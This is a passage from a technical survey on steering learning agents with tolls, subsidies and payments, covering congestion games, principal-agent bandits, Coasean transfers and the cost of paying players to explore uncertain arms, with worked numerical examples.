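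The worst cases are fragile, however. In the three-arm example, as the second-best arm's value approaches 1 and the worst arm's approaches 0, the efficient total approaches twice that of the bad equilibrium, but neither player has much reason to stay where it is. Hill, Collins and Brown (2026) prove a general version of this for congestion costs in *On the Fragility of Worst-Case Nash Equilibria in Atomic Congestion Games*. In any game that attains the worst-case ratio, every player is indifferent between its equilibrium choice and its choice in the optimal allocation.

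Occasional mistakes can move players out of such an equilibrium. *Pigouvian Pricing and Stochastic Evolutionary Implementation* (Sandholm, 2005) considers players who revise their choices one at a time and usually pick the best option. Under the logit rule, the probability of a choice is proportional to exp(net reward/ν), where ν measures how often players err. If each player pays for the harm they currently do, the long-run share of time that players spend in any allocation is proportional to exp(welfare/ν). As mistakes become rare, players therefore spend almost all their time at the welfare optimum.

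In the original two-arm example with ν = 0.1, players are on different arms about 98% of the time with this toll. Without it, they are together on A about 69% of the time. These are long-run frequencies, and a group may take a long time to leave a bad equilibrium if leaving requires mistakes that lower a player's payoff.

### Travellers who learn from their own trips

Marginal-cost tolls work better when each player has a negligible effect on the others. On a fixed network, they become optimal as the number of drivers grows. A fixed toll can then be enough, because one driver's choice barely changes the harm from crowding. Fudenberg and He prove that this remains true when travellers have to learn the delays themselves, in the limit as travellers become very patient.

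In the model, a large population travels repeatedly through a road network, each person between a given origin and destination. The delay on each road is random with mean ax + b, where x is the share of travellers using the road and the constants a and b may differ between roads. Travellers see the delays on their own route but not delays elsewhere, traffic volumes or other people's choices. After each trip, each traveller leaves with a fixed probability, and a newcomer with the original beliefs replaces them. Travellers choose routes to minimise expected discounted cost, including any tolls. Their effective discount factor β is the pure time discount factor multiplied by the probability of staying for another trip.

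Fudenberg and He study stationary traffic, in which travellers' choices reproduce the delays they are learning about. As β rises, travellers explore more, which changes the traffic and therefore the delays. Their result that patient players lose little from imperfect learning still applies because it holds uniformly over all the delays traffic could produce.

The proof requires, roughly, that players' initial beliefs not put too much or too little weight on any region of possible delays, compared with a standard family of smooth beliefs. Without such a restriction, patience may not help. In one counterexample, a player puts a probability of about 0.9 on a single exact description of two arms. No matter how patient it is, it stays forever on an arm that yields 1/2, although the other yields 1.

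The toll on each road is fixed at ax*, where x* is the road's share of traffic in the pattern that minimises total travel time. To see why this works, let C(x) be the sum of x(ax + b) over all roads, which is total travel time. Let G be the average amount that travellers could save by switching to their cheapest route, counting time and tolls and holding traffic fixed. In stationary traffic, G equals travellers' average regret. Multiplying out gives

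Σ (x − x*)(ax + b + ax*) = Σ [x(ax + b) − x*(ax* + b)] = C(x) − C(x*),

because the terms in a·x·x* cancel. The factor ax + b + ax* is the current cost of using a road, including the toll. The left side is therefore what travellers now pay in total, minus what they would pay at the same prices if they followed the efficient routes. Those routes cannot cost less than the cheapest ones available, so the difference is at most G. Hence

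C(x) − C(x*) ≤ G.

Each unit of average regret therefore adds at most one unit of travel time. Since regret goes to zero as β approaches 1, total travel time approaches the minimum.

Without tolls, the same approach gives a weaker guarantee. Travellers now compare travel times only, so C(x) ≤ Σ x*(ax + b) + G. Each term in this sum equals x*(ax* + b) + ax*(x − x*), and the last part is at most ax²/4. Adding up gives C(x) ≤ C(x*) + C(x)/4 + G, or

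C(x) ≤ (4/3)(C(x*) + G).

Patient learners may therefore take up to a third longer than necessary in total, even after their regret has vanished.

To set the tolls exactly, the designer must know each road's slope a and its efficient load x*. Fudenberg and He show that if the toll on every route is within e of the right amount, the excess travel time is at most G + 2e. The actual excess can be much smaller than this bound. In their two-route example, a toll that is off by 0.05 adds only 0.0025 to total travel time once travellers are patient, while the bound is 0.10.

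### How the toll can deter exploration

In that example, commuters choose between route B, which always takes 1/2, and route A, which causes a delay of 1 with probability x and no delay otherwise. Here x is the share of commuters on A. Total travel time is

x² + (1 − x)/2,

which is lowest at x = 1/4, where it equals 7/16. Without a toll, patient commuters approach x = 1/2, where the routes take equally long on average and total time is 1/2. The marginal-cost toll on A is 1/4, because a = 1 and x* = 1/4. The routes then cost the same when x + 1/4 = 1/2, so patient commuters approach the efficient split.

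But newcomers are pessimistic about A. Their belief about its delay probability θ has density 3θ², so they expect a delay of 3/4. Someone who always takes B has an average discounted cost of 1/2. Someone who starts with A has a cost of at least (1 − β) × 3/4, even if all later trips are free. So if β < 1/3, nobody ever tries A, and it stays empty even though it would have no delay. The toll raises the expected cost of the first trip to 1, so by the same argument nobody tries A if β < 1/2.

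The true cutoffs are much higher, because later trips are not free. Suppose one trip revealed θ exactly, which is more than any real trip could do. The traveller's cost on each later trip would then be the smaller of θ and 1/2, which averages 31/64 under the initial belief. Even then, trying A would be worthwhile only if β were above 16/17, about 0.94. With the toll, the average later cost would be 511/1024, barely below B's cost of 1/2, and β would have to be above 512/513, about 0.998.

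The difference is large because the toll makes trying A more expensive and also makes it less likely that A will prove worth using. Without the toll, A is worth using if θ is below 1/2, which newcomers think has a probability of 1/8. The toll lowers that threshold to 1/4, and they think the probability that θ is below 1/4 is only 1/64.

Fudenberg and He also show that untolled commuters start with A when β³ is above 70/71 (β above about 0.9953). Commuters with β = 0.997, who look ahead over roughly 330 trips, therefore try A if it is free but never try it if the toll is 1/4. With the toll, everyone stays on B and total travel time is 1/2, the same as in the crowded equilibrium the toll was meant to correct.

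A toll that corrects crowding can therefore stop people from discovering that a route is good. In the earlier two-arm example, the toll had the opposite effect because it fell on the arm that players already knew. A designer should be most careful with fixed tolls on options that few people have tried.

One remedy is a toll that varies with traffic. Sandholm's would be x on route A, so commuters would pay no toll to try the route when it is empty. If they expect the posted toll to last, those with β = 0.997 will try A, so it cannot stay empty. Another remedy is to subsidise early trips, which separates the payment for exploration from the toll for crowding.

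### Charging for one route or paying for the other

When the number of commuters is fixed, only the price difference between the two routes affects their choices, so a subsidy of 1/4 on B leads to the same traffic as a toll of 1/4 on A and deters exploration of A just as much. At the efficient split, however, the toll raises 1/16 per commuter for the designer, while the subsidy costs the designer 3/16 per commuter.

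The designer can balance the budget by returning the toll revenue equally to everyone. Commuters on A then pay a net 3/16 and those on B receive 1/16. Including these payments, a trip costs 7/16 on either route, down from 1/2 in the untolled equilibrium, so everyone is better off. In Sandholm's model, a combination of tolls and subsidies can always balance the budget in this way if demand is fixed. If people can decide not to travel, the level of the payments matters too, since tolls discourage trips and subsidies attract them.

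*The Effectiveness of Subsidies and Tolls in Congestion Games* (Ferguson, Brown and Marden, 2021) compares the two when payments cannot exceed a given fraction of a road's delay. Multiplying all routes' costs by the same positive number leaves travellers' choices unchanged. A marginal-cost toll raises the cost of an affine road from ax + b to 2ax + b. Halving this on every road gives ax + b/2, so a constant subsidy of b/2 on each road leads to the same choices as the toll.

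The subsidy never exceeds half the delay, while the toll can equal nearly all of it. If payments are capped at half the delay, subsidies can therefore make traffic optimal, but the best toll of this kind leaves a worst-case ratio of about 1.07. The cap limits the payment relative to the delay, not the designer's total spending, so subsidies may still be more expensive, as they are in the two-route example.

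Tolls have the advantage when the designer doesn't know how travellers weigh money against time. Suppose a traveller counts each unit of money as s units of time, while the designer assumes s = 1. The designer sets payments so that a traveller with s = 1 would face λ times the marginal-cost price, where λ = 1 is the ordinary toll and λ = 1/2 is the subsidy just described. The traveller's actual cost is then

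(1 − s) × delay + sλ × (delay + marginal-cost toll).

The first term is the error from misjudging s. When λ is large, the second term dominates, and travellers rank routes almost correctly whatever their value of s. The table shows what happens in the two-route example if every commuter knows the routes and has the same s.

| Payment scheme | Share on A and total time if s = 2 | Share on A and total time if s = 1/2 |
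|---|---|---|
| Subsidy of 1/4 on B (λ = 1/2) | 0, 0.500 | 0.375, 0.453 |
| Marginal-cost toll of x on A (λ = 1) | 0.167, 0.444 | 0.333, 0.444 |
| Tolls of 19x on A and 4.5 on B (λ = 10) | 0.244, 0.438 | 0.262, 0.438 |

Ferguson and colleagues find a similar pattern in a network with two groups, one with s = 2 and the other with s = 1/2. Total delay is 1.47 times the minimum without payments, 1.32 times with a subsidy and 1.04 times with a marginal-cost toll. They prove that, for a broad class of delay functions, large enough tolls can bring total delay as close to the minimum as desired. No subsidy rule based only on each road's own delay function can do this across such a class, however large the payments.

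Very large tolls are practical only if people must travel or the designer returns the money. In the two-route example, equal refunds would not change anyone's choice of route. The scheme is robust because the price difference between the routes reacts strongly to traffic, which doesn't depend on the designer keeping the money. This strong reaction also encourages exploration. When A is empty, the last scheme in the table charges nothing on A and 4.5 on B, so even a myopic commuter who expects a delay of 3/4 on A will try it. But if all commuters respond at once, the toll on A jumps from 0 to 19 and sends them all back to B. Tolls that react this strongly are suitable only if people change routes gradually.

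## How can a designer find the right payment without knowing the arms or the players?

Most of the tolls in the previous section require the designer to know how good each arm is or how steeply delays rise with traffic. A designer who lacks this knowledge can still post a payment, watch how players respond, and adjust the payment. How much the designer learns from each response depends on how many players there are and whether they already know the arms.

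### Learning tolls from settled traffic

*Learning Optimal Tax Design in Nonatomic Congestion Games* (Cui, Fazel and Du, 2025) considers a road network with very many drivers. The designer doesn't know how delay on any road depends on traffic. It posts a toll schedule for each road and waits until no driver can gain by changing route. It then sees the traffic and delay on every road and can post new schedules. The drivers know the costs they face, so only the designer is learning.

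A designer who knew the delay functions would charge the marginal-cost toll, which is a road's traffic times the slope of its delay function. One settled traffic pattern shows a road's delay at only one level of traffic, so the designer needs two slightly different patterns to find the slope.

In the earlier two-route example, route B always takes 1/2 and route A's average delay equals its share of commuters. Without a toll, the designer sees half the commuters on A and a delay of 0.50. A toll of 0.02 on A lowers the share to 48% and the delay to 0.48. The slope of delay against share is therefore 1, and the right toll at this level of traffic is about 0.5. The designer cannot assume that the slope is the same elsewhere, but it can set a toll that rises in a straight line from 0 when A is empty to 0.5 when A carries half the commuters. Under this schedule, A's share settles at 1/4, where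 the designer can measure the slope again. Cui and colleagues build toll schedules for a whole network this way, one measured point at a time.

A small change in a toll can move so many drivers that the designer learns little from it. If two roads have equal and constant delays, for example, any toll on one of them sends everyone to the other. Cui and colleagues therefore add a small charge to every road, equal to ε times its traffic. If the two roads carry all the traffic, an extra toll of δ on one of them then moves only a fraction δ/(2ε) of the drivers. The added charge makes the tolls slightly wrong, so ε has to be small.

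A small change in the toll can also move nobody, so some levels of traffic never appear unless the designer explores. Suppose every driver uses road A, which takes 0.40, because road B takes 0.90 however many people use it. If the designer knows that the right toll on A is at most 0.30, it can stop exploring. A's travel time plus toll would be at most 0.70, which is still below 0.90, so everyone should use A whatever the slope of its travel time is.

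If the right toll could be as high as 0.80, the designer needs more information. It raises the toll to 0.50, where drivers are indifferent between A and B, and then to 0.53. Suppose 5% of them switch to B and the delay on A falls by 0.03 to 0.37. The slope is then 0.03/0.05 = 0.6, so the right toll with everyone on A is 0.60. At that toll, A would cost 1.00, which is more than B, so some drivers should use B.

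The number of measurements depends on β, a known limit on how quickly the slope of a delay function can change. Cui and colleagues use about 2β/ε traffic levels per road. In each round, the designer either learns the toll for a new level on some road or establishes that no toll it still considers possible would change the traffic. With F roads, it therefore finishes within 2Fβ/ε rounds, using at most two sets of tolls in each. The resulting total delay is within 6εF of the minimum. For a final error of at most e, the designer sets ε = e/(6F), which gives a bound of 12F²β/e rounds. This bound does not depend on the number of routes, which can grow exponentially with the number of roads.

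For ten roads, β = 1 and e = 0.1, the bound is 12,000 rounds and 24,000 sets of tolls, whereas trying every combination of approximate toll schedules could take around 10^100 sets. If traffic took a week to settle after each change, 24,000 changes would still take more than 450 years. A designer may finish much sooner if many traffic levels never matter, but Cui and colleagues conjecture that no method can improve on the bound's order in the worst case.

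Their proof also assumes that delays and marginal-cost tolls never fall as traffic rises. They leave open what happens with small groups, and with players who keep regret low without settling into an equilibrium.

### Searching for one player's price

A single player who knows its own rewards gives the designer an immediate answer to each offer. Scheid, Tiapkin and colleagues (2024) study this case in *Incentivized Learning in Principal-Agent Bandit Games*. When the player picks arm a, it gets a fixed reward s_a between 0 and 1, and the designer gets a random reward with mean θ_a. The designer knows neither s_a nor θ_a. In each round it offers a payment for one arm, and the player picks the arm with the highest total of reward and payment.

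The smallest payment that moves the player to arm a is max s − s_a, where max s is the player's reward from its favorite arm. After paying, the designer keeps θ_a + s_a − max s. Since max s is the same for every arm, a designer who cares only about its own net reward chooses the arm with the highest sum of both rewards, θ_a + s_a. The designer also keeps the entire gain, because the player ends up with max s, as it would have without payments.

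In the earlier two-arm example, suppose the first player always stays on A and the designer acts on its behalf. If the second player joins A, both players get 0.45. If the second player chooses B instead, it gets 0.30 and the first player gets 0.90. The smallest payment that moves the second player to B is therefore 0.15, but the designer has to discover this.

Scheid and colleagues begin with a binary search, in which each offer halves the range that could contain the required payment. The first five offers for B are:

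| Offer for choosing B | Player's choice | Required payment is between |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5000 | B | 0 and 0.5000 |
| 0.2500 | B | 0 and 0.2500 |
| 0.1250 | A | 0.1250 and 0.2500 |
| 0.1875 | B | 0.1250 and 0.1875 |
| 0.1563 | B | 0.1250 and 0.1563 |

For T total rounds, the search uses log₂T offers per arm, rounded up, which is ten when T is 1,000. After ten offers, the range for B is 0.1494 to 0.1504. The designer adds 1/T to the upper end to avoid ties, giving a payment of 0.1514. For A, which the player prefers anyway, the same procedure gives about 0.002.

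In the remaining 980 rounds, the designer runs any standard bandit algorithm on its reward minus the payment. This net reward averages about 0.448 for A and 0.749 for B, so the designer learns to pay for B. Compared with paying exactly 0.15 for B from the start, the designer loses about 5.7 to the search and at most another 1.4 to overpaying afterwards.

In general, not knowing the player's preferences adds little to the usual regret from learning about the arms. With K arms, the search and overpayment add regret of order K log T. The bandit stage adds at most order √(KT log T) if the designer uses UCB, a standard algorithm that picks the arm with the highest plausible mean. If the best arm is better than the others by a fixed margin, total regret grows only as log T. When the set of arms changes over time and each arm is described by d features, Scheid and colleagues get regret of order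 d√T log T.

These bounds assume that the player responds to each offer as if it were the last. A far-sighted player could pretend to need 0.40 for B. In the example, it would give up only about 1.1 by refusing offers during the search and would then receive 0.25 more each time it chose B. The designer would still pay the 0.40, because it would keep 0.50 when the player chose B, compared with 0.45 when the player chose A.

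### When the player is still learning

In *Principal-Agent Bandit Games with Self-Interested and Exploratory Learning Agents*, Liu and Ratliff (2025) study a player that estimates each arm's reward with a running average instead of knowing it. The player picks the arm with the highest average plus payment, so the required payment changes as the averages do.

This can make an ordinary binary search fail. Suppose the player has averaged 0.45 over ten visits to A and 0.30 on B, and the designer has narrowed the payment for B to between 0.125 and 0.156. The designer offers 0.141, and the player refuses and chooses A. If A yields 1, its average rises to 0.50 and the required payment to 0.20. Every later offer within the range is then too low, and the search settles on a payment that doesn't work.

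Liu and Ratliff add a check in which the designer repeats the last accepted offer after each refusal and stops the search if the player refuses that too. The designer then adds a margin to its estimate, large enough to cover likely changes in the player's averages. The margin shrinks as observations accumulate.

The designer must also keep paying for some visits to arms it has rejected. One of them may be the player's favorite, and the required payment for every other arm depends on how much the player likes its favorite. An estimate of that value based on only a few visits could change substantially with one more reward. Liu and Ratliff spread these visits so that their total cost grows only as √T, up to logarithmic factors.

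To decide which arms to reject, the designer has to compare the arms by the sum of both parties' estimates, but it can't see the player's. So it offers a payment of 1 plus its own estimate on each remaining arm, and adds a small bonus to the arm it is testing. In the example, the designer's estimates are 0.45 for A and 0.90 for B, so it could test A by offering 1.55 on A, including a 0.10 bonus, and 1.90 on B. The player adds its own estimates to these payments, gets 2.00 for A and 2.20 for B, and chooses B, so the designer rejects A. These offers are expensive, but the designer makes them only a few times.

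The designer's regret is of order √(KT log(KT)), within a logarithmic factor of the best possible. It is measured against a designer who always knows the payment that the player's current averages require, so the bound applies to the designer's loss and not to the loss of total welfare.

A refusal is harder to interpret if the player sometimes explores, because the player may be trying another arm for reasons unrelated to the offer. Liu and Ratliff allow any pattern of exploration whose probability in round t is at most a known constant times √(log(2t)/t). With a constant of 1, this limit is about 3% in round 10,000. The designer repeats each search several times, so that at least one is likely to be free of exploration, and then tries the resulting payments from lowest to highest until the player accepts often enough. The designer rejects an arm only if the player turns it down in most of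 several tests.

This raises the regret bound to order K^(1/3)T^(2/3), ignoring logarithms. If the player knows the true means and explores only occasionally, the bound returns to order √(KT). Earlier work had reached only T^(11/12) for that easier case. Over a million rounds, √T is 1,000, T^(2/3) is 10,000, and T^(11/12) is about 316,000, leaving out constants and logarithms in the bounds.

### Can one player pay another?

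A player who suffers from crowding might pay the others directly, without a designer. Under the Coase theorem, such bargaining leads to an efficient outcome if rights are clear and transaction costs are low. Who holds the rights affects only how the players divide the gains.

In the two-arm example, if anyone may use A, the first player must pay the second 0.15 to choose B, and they end up with 0.75 and 0.45. If A belongs to the first player instead, the second player would have to pay at least 0.45 for permission to share A and would have nothing left. The second player therefore chooses B, and they end up with 0.90 and 0.30. Total welfare is 1.20 in both cases.

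*Learning to Mitigate Externalities* (Scheid, Capitaine and colleagues, 2024) proves a version of this theorem for two players who must both learn their rewards. The upstream player's choice of arm affects both players, while the downstream player's choice affects only itself. Without payments, welfare loss grows in proportion to the number of rounds if the upstream player keeps its regret low and its favorite arm is not the best for the two together. In the example, where the second player is upstream, the loss is 0.30 per round.

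Suppose the upstream player has the right to choose and the downstream player may pay it. The upstream player can always get the reward from its favorite arm, which is 0.45 in the example. The most the downstream player can keep is the highest possible welfare minus this amount, or 0.75. These two benchmarks for regret add up to the highest possible welfare. Payments cancel when the players' actual rewards are added, so the welfare loss is at most the sum of their regrets. If both players keep regret low, average welfare approaches the optimum.

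The downstream player finds the right payment by binary search, offering one price for a long stretch of rounds at each step. It can learn little from a single refusal, because the upstream player may use any learning rule that meets the regret condition. Scheid and colleagues assume that, in any stretch of n rounds with a fixed payment for each arm, the upstream player's regret is very likely to be at most C·n^κ, where κ is below 1. If an offer exceeds the required payment by x, each refusal adds at least x to the upstream player's regret. Under this bound, it can therefore refuse at most C·n^κ/x times, which is a small fraction of the rounds when the stretch is long enough.

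These stretches are very long. For an upstream player using a version of UCB, which has κ = 1/2, the suggested settings require five stretches of about 31,600 rounds for each arm when there are a million rounds. The search takes about 316,000 rounds for two arms, and for ten arms it would take more than the million available. The regret bound grows as T^(3/4), ignoring logarithms.

The rate follows from a trade-off that the payer still faces after the search. Paying x more than necessary costs xT over T rounds, while the upstream player may still refuse about T^κ/x times. The total loss is smallest when x is about T^((κ−1)/2), which gives a loss of order T^((κ+1)/2), or T^(3/4) when κ is 1/2. Scheid and some of the same colleagues later proved that no payment rule can guarantee a better rate if it can rely only on the other player's regret bound.

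As Liu and Ratliff point out, the regret condition also rules out a simple player who always picks the arm with the best average so far, because that player may never return to a good arm after a few bad draws. The model is further limited because harm runs in only one direction, whereas players who share an arm harm each other. The two-arm example fits the model only while the first player stays on A.

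### Chains of players and changing conditions

*Online Decision-Making in Tree-Like Multi-Agent Games with Transfers* (Scheid, Boursier and colleagues, 2025) extends the result to players arranged in a tree. Each player's reward depends on its own action and those of the players directly below it, whom it can pay in each round. The player waits until those below have learned to respond to payments, searches for the amounts they require, and then runs a bandit algorithm over all combinations of its own action and theirs. If every player has five actions, a player with three others directly below it has 625 combinations.

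Average welfare approaches the optimum without a central designer, but convergence can be extremely slow. A player at level d, counting from the bottom, has a regret bound of order T^(1 − 1/(2d²)). Ignoring constants and logarithms, this bound gives an average loss per round, after a million rounds, of about 0.18 at level 2 and 0.46 at level 3, where mean rewards lie between 0 and 1. Reducing the level 3 figure to 0.1 would take 10^18 rounds. Applying the two-player rate level by level would suggest regret of order T^(1 − 1/2^d), and the paper's bound is better only from level 7 upward.

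In *Microeconomic Foundations of Multi-Agent Learning*, Helou (2026) lets the player's action change future conditions as well as current rewards. The payment must then cover the player's long-run loss. If an action reduces the player's reward by 0.1 now and 0.3 later, the payer must offer 0.4. The payer has to find such a payment for every combination of condition and action before it can use a learning algorithm to choose among them. Helou concludes that average welfare approaches the optimum if the player has low regret and every condition occurs often enough.

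However, Helou's regret condition is too weak, because it compares the player with the policy that would be best for it without payments. A player could satisfy the condition by always following that policy and ignoring every offer. The condition should instead require the player to do nearly as well as the best policy given the payments. Helou's simulation shows that a flat subsidy for a cleaner but costlier action reduces pollution and raises welfare, but it doesn't test the search procedure.

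### When every player can offer payments

In the Coase models, each payment goes in a fixed direction. *Games with Payments between Learning Agents* (Kolumbus, Halpern and Tardos, 2024) lets every player offer payments to every other player. Each player first commits to a rule for what it will pay after each combination of actions. Learning programs with low regret then play the game on the players' behalf and take these payments into account.

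Kolumbus and colleagues show that, in many games, at least one player gains by offering payments if nobody else does. They also give an exact test for whether a player can gain by paying for the efficient outcome when it is not an equilibrium. For each of the other players, the test takes the most that player could get if everyone else played their part in the efficient outcome, and subtracts what that player gets now. Paying is worthwhile if the gain in welfare exceeds the sum of these differences.

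In the two-arm example with equal splitting, the second player could get 0.45 by joining the first on A, which is what it already gets, so the difference is zero. The welfare gain of 0.30 exceeds this difference, so the first player can profit by paying the second 0.15. After the payment, the first player's reward is higher by the full 0.30.

With only two players, neither is worse off in an equilibrium with payments than without them. A player who was worse off could stop making its own payments and return whatever it received, which would restore the original game. The outcome may still be far from efficient.

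Suppose two players earn 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, the cooperator gets nothing and the defector gets 100 if it is the first player but only 3 if it is the second. In one equilibrium, the second player pays the first slightly more than 1 to cooperate and keeps almost 2. Both are better off than if they had both defected, but total welfare is 3 instead of a possible 100. The first player would rather pay the second to cooperate, but the second has promised to hand over the maximum permitted payment if its own program ever cooperates. No permitted offer from the first player can make up for that. Since the first player's payoff from defecting alone could be arbitrarily large, the price of anarchy has no upper limit even with payments.

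A similar race to commit can arise under the collision rule. Either player can secure A by promising to pay the other a large amount if its own program ever chooses B. The other program then learns to choose B, and nobody has to pay. But if both players make this promise, both programs choose A in nearly every round and earn nothing.

Payments can also harm people outside the bargain. In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays the second-highest bid. Kolumbus and colleagues find an equilibrium in which the bidder with the highest value pays the others a negligible amount to bid zero, leaving the seller with almost nothing. In a first-price auction, the winner pays its own bid. If two bidders value the item at 1 and 0.5, the higher-value bidder does best by paying the other 0.25 whenever it bids zero. The seller's revenue then falls from 0.50 to about 0.10. Total welfare,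 including the seller's revenue, falls by almost 9%, because the lower-value bidder sometimes wins. A designer who auctions access to an arm could face the same problem.

A payment between two players can also hurt a player outside the deal. Suppose arm A is worth 0.9 and arm B is worth 0.6, two players share A equally, and a third can use only B. The first player can pay the second 0.15 to move to B. The first player's reward then rises from 0.45 to 0.75, the second still gets 0.45 including the payment, and the third drops from 0.60 to 0.30. Total welfare is unchanged. The third player could try to outbid the first, but that would cost it money as well.

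In larger groups, nobody may be willing to make even a useful payment. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) notes that Coase acknowledged that private bargaining breaks down with large numbers. Suppose ten players share A, which is worth 0.9, and B is empty and worth 0.05. Paying one player 0.04 to move to B would raise total welfare by 0.05, but each of the other nine would gain only 0.01. At least five of them would have to split the payment for each contributor to benefit, and each would prefer that others paid. A designer who knows the means could instead charge 0.045 for using A and return the revenue equally to all ten. One player would then move to B, and everyone would be better off.

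## What does it cost to pay players to try uncertain arms?

Players may need payments to explore even when arms never get crowded, because of the information externality. The total cost depends on how many trials the designer needs and how much worse the uncertain arm looks at each trial than the arm players prefer.

### The smallest payment that works

In *Inducing Exploration in Service Platforms*, Bimpikis and Papanastasiou describe a customer choosing between provider A, with eight good reviews and two bad ones, and provider B, with one of each. If the customer estimates quality by the share of good reviews, A is worth 0.80 and B 0.50. The customer chooses A, and so does every later customer as long as more than half of A's reviews are good. In their model, the initial reviews still leave a 20% chance that B is better.

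A customer who chooses B gives up 0.30 in expected reward, so a payment of 0.30 makes B as attractive as A. As in Scheid and colleagues' model, the smallest payment that moves a myopic player is the gap between the rewards it expects from its favorite arm and from the arm the designer wants tried. But here the designer sees the same reviews as the customers, so it can calculate the gap instead of searching for it.

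Suppose the designer pays four customers in a row to try B, and the second-to-last has a bad experience:

| Customer | B's reviews so far | Estimate of B | Payment | New review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 good, 1 bad | 0.50 | 0.30 | Good |
| Second | 2 good, 1 bad | 0.67 | 0.13 | Good |
| Third | 3 good, 1 bad | 0.75 | 0.05 | Bad |
| Fourth | 3 good, 2 bad | 0.60 | 0.20 | Good |

The designer spends 0.68 in all. Each customer expects 0.80 including the payment, the same as from A. Good reviews make the next trial cheaper, and once B's estimate passes 0.80, customers choose it without being paid. (A fixed toll on an untried arm, like the one in the commuter example, widens the gap instead.)

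### How much reward a budget can buy

In *Incentivizing exploration* (Frazier, Kempe and colleagues, 2014), a new myopic player arrives in each round. Players and designer share a prior belief about every arm and see all past results. The designer discounts rewards and payments by a factor γ per round. Let OPT be the expected discounted reward of a designer who could choose the arms directly. Frazier and colleagues ask what share ρ of OPT a designer can guarantee, for any set of arms, with expected discounted payments of at most b × OPT.

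Their answer is that the designer can guarantee ρ if √b + √(1 − ρ) is above √γ, and cannot if it is below. The largest share of reward the designer may have to lose is therefore

1 − ρ = (√γ − √b)².

For γ = 0.99, this gives:

| Budget, as a share of OPT | Reward the designer can guarantee, as a share of OPT |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1% |
| 1% | 20% |
| 4% | 37% |
| 25% | 75% |
| 50% | 92% |
| 99% | 100% |

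Payments have diminishing returns. A designer who can spend 1% of OPT can guarantee twenty times as much reward as one who can spend nothing, but closing the last 8% of the gap takes almost half of OPT. These figures are for the worst possible set of arms, and many problems need far smaller payments.

The designer can reach this guarantee by paying only some of the players. In each round, it lets the player choose freely with probability p, and otherwise pays the player to follow a policy that explores well. Han, Kempe and Qiang (2018), in *Incentivizing Exploration with Heterogeneous Value of Money*, set out the argument in a more general form. Suppose the designer wants to maximise reward minus λ times its payments. If the player's favorite arm has expected reward x and the policy's arm has expected reward y, the payment is x − y and the round is worth

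px + (1 − p)[y − λ(x − y)].

When p = λ/(1 + λ), the terms in x cancel and the round is worth exactly y, because the extra reward from players who choose freely covers the cost of paying the others. With λ = 1, half the players choose freely. In the first round of the review example, the average reward is then 0.65 and the average payment is 0.15, which leaves 0.50, the estimate for B.

The designer's loss comes from delay, because the policy moves forward only in the rounds the designer pays for. Waiting for these rounds has the same effect as discounting each step of the policy by

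η = (1 − p)γ / (1 − pγ),

which is less than γ. The designer therefore uses the policy that is optimal for η. The value of the whole scheme is at least (1 − η)/(1 − γ) times that policy's value at discount factor η, since the scheme spends several rounds on each step. Frazier and colleagues prove that the policy's value is in turn at least ((1 − γ)/(1 − η))² × OPT. Multiplying the two factors gives a guarantee of

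(1 − γ)/(1 − η) = 1 − pγ = 1 − γλ/(1 + λ).

To turn this into a guarantee for a fixed budget, the designer adds back λb and chooses the λ that minimizes the sum. This gives 1 − (√γ − √b)², as above.

A case that Frazier and colleagues call "diamonds in the rough" shows that no scheme can do better. One safe arm gives 1 − γ in every round, or 1 in total. The other arms, of which there are infinitely many, are risky. Almost all of them are worthless, but a very rare one gives an enormous reward in every round, and one trial reveals which kind an arm is. On average, a risky arm gives B times as much per round as the safe arm, where B is below 1, so myopic players never try one. A designer who could choose the arms directly would keep searching, for a total expected reward of B/(1 − γ).

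When γ = 0.99 and B = 0.048, searching is worth about 4.8, compared with 1 from the safe arm. Paying for every trial would cost about 0.95, but a budget of 4% of OPT is only 0.19, enough to search in a fifth of the rounds. The expected reward is about 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 4.8, or 37% of OPT, which matches the table. This value of B is the worst for a designer with this budget, because a higher B would make each trial cheaper and a lower B would reduce the loss from not searching.

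### Players who value money differently

A discount that persuades an amateur photographer to try an unfamiliar camera may not persuade a professional. Han and colleagues give each player a conversion rate r, so that a payment of c is worth rc to the player. Getting a player to switch arms then costs the gap in expected reward between the player's preferred arm and the designer's choice, divided by r. The designer knows how r varies in the population and may see a signal about each player's rate, such as past purchases.

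Suppose half the players have r = 2, half have r = 1/2, and the designer can tell them apart. With λ = 1 and γ = 0.99, the designer does best by always paying the first group half the gap and paying the second group twice the gap one time in six. About 42% of players then choose freely, and reward minus payments is at least 59% of OPT. If all players had r = 1, the guarantee would be 50%.

If the designer cannot tell the groups apart, it can offer one player in nine twice the gap and the rest half the gap, which only the first group accepts. The same calculation then gives a guarantee of 56%. Han and colleagues prove that a more informative signal never lowers the best guarantee. They also show that players who value each extra dollar less than the last are, in the worst case, no harder to motivate with payments than players who value money at suitably chosen fixed rates.

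### Payments without a shared prior

Players may have no prior beliefs and choose the arm with the highest average reward so far. Wang and Huang (2018), in *Multi-armed Bandits with Compensation*, measure the designer's regret and total payments separately for such players, because the two can differ sharply in a single round. Suppose an arm with mean 0.9 has averaged only 0.1 by chance, while an arm with mean 0.1 has averaged 0.9. Players will choose the worse arm without payment, which causes a regret of 0.8. The designer must pay 0.8 to move a player to the better arm, even though that choice causes no regret.

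Without payments, regret can grow in proportion to the number of rounds, T. Wang and Huang prove that if the designer pays players to follow the choices of the UCB algorithm, regret and total payments both grow only as log T. In round t, UCB adds a bonus of √(2 log t / n) to the average reward of an arm with n observations, then picks the arm with the highest sum.

A payment can never exceed the chosen arm's bonus, since otherwise UCB would have picked the players' favorite instead. The bonus shrinks as observations accumulate. An arm whose mean is Δ below the best is chosen at most about 8 log T / Δ² times, and adding up the bonuses over those visits gives at most 8 log T / Δ. The best arm may also need payments after a run of bad luck, but only until players have chosen it more often than any other. This at most doubles the total. With N arms, payments are therefore at most

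Σ 16 log T / Δ + 2Nπ²/3,

where the sum is over the inferior arms.

For arms with means 0.9 and 0.3, the bound on total payments is 259 after 10,000 rounds and 382 after a million, so the bound on the average payment per round falls from 0.026 to 0.0004. Total payments grow slowly because the designer needs fewer trials as it learns, and because most of those trials are of arms that look nearly as good as the favorite or that it has rarely tried.

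Wang and Huang also prove that, for some sets of arms, no designer with similarly low regret can keep payments below order log T. Any such designer must keep testing inferior arms occasionally, and each test costs about Δ once the averages are accurate. But the constants in the upper and lower bounds are far apart. In this example, the lower bound after 10,000 rounds is only about 5, up to a constant factor, so actual payments may be much smaller than 259.

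### When payment changes the feedback

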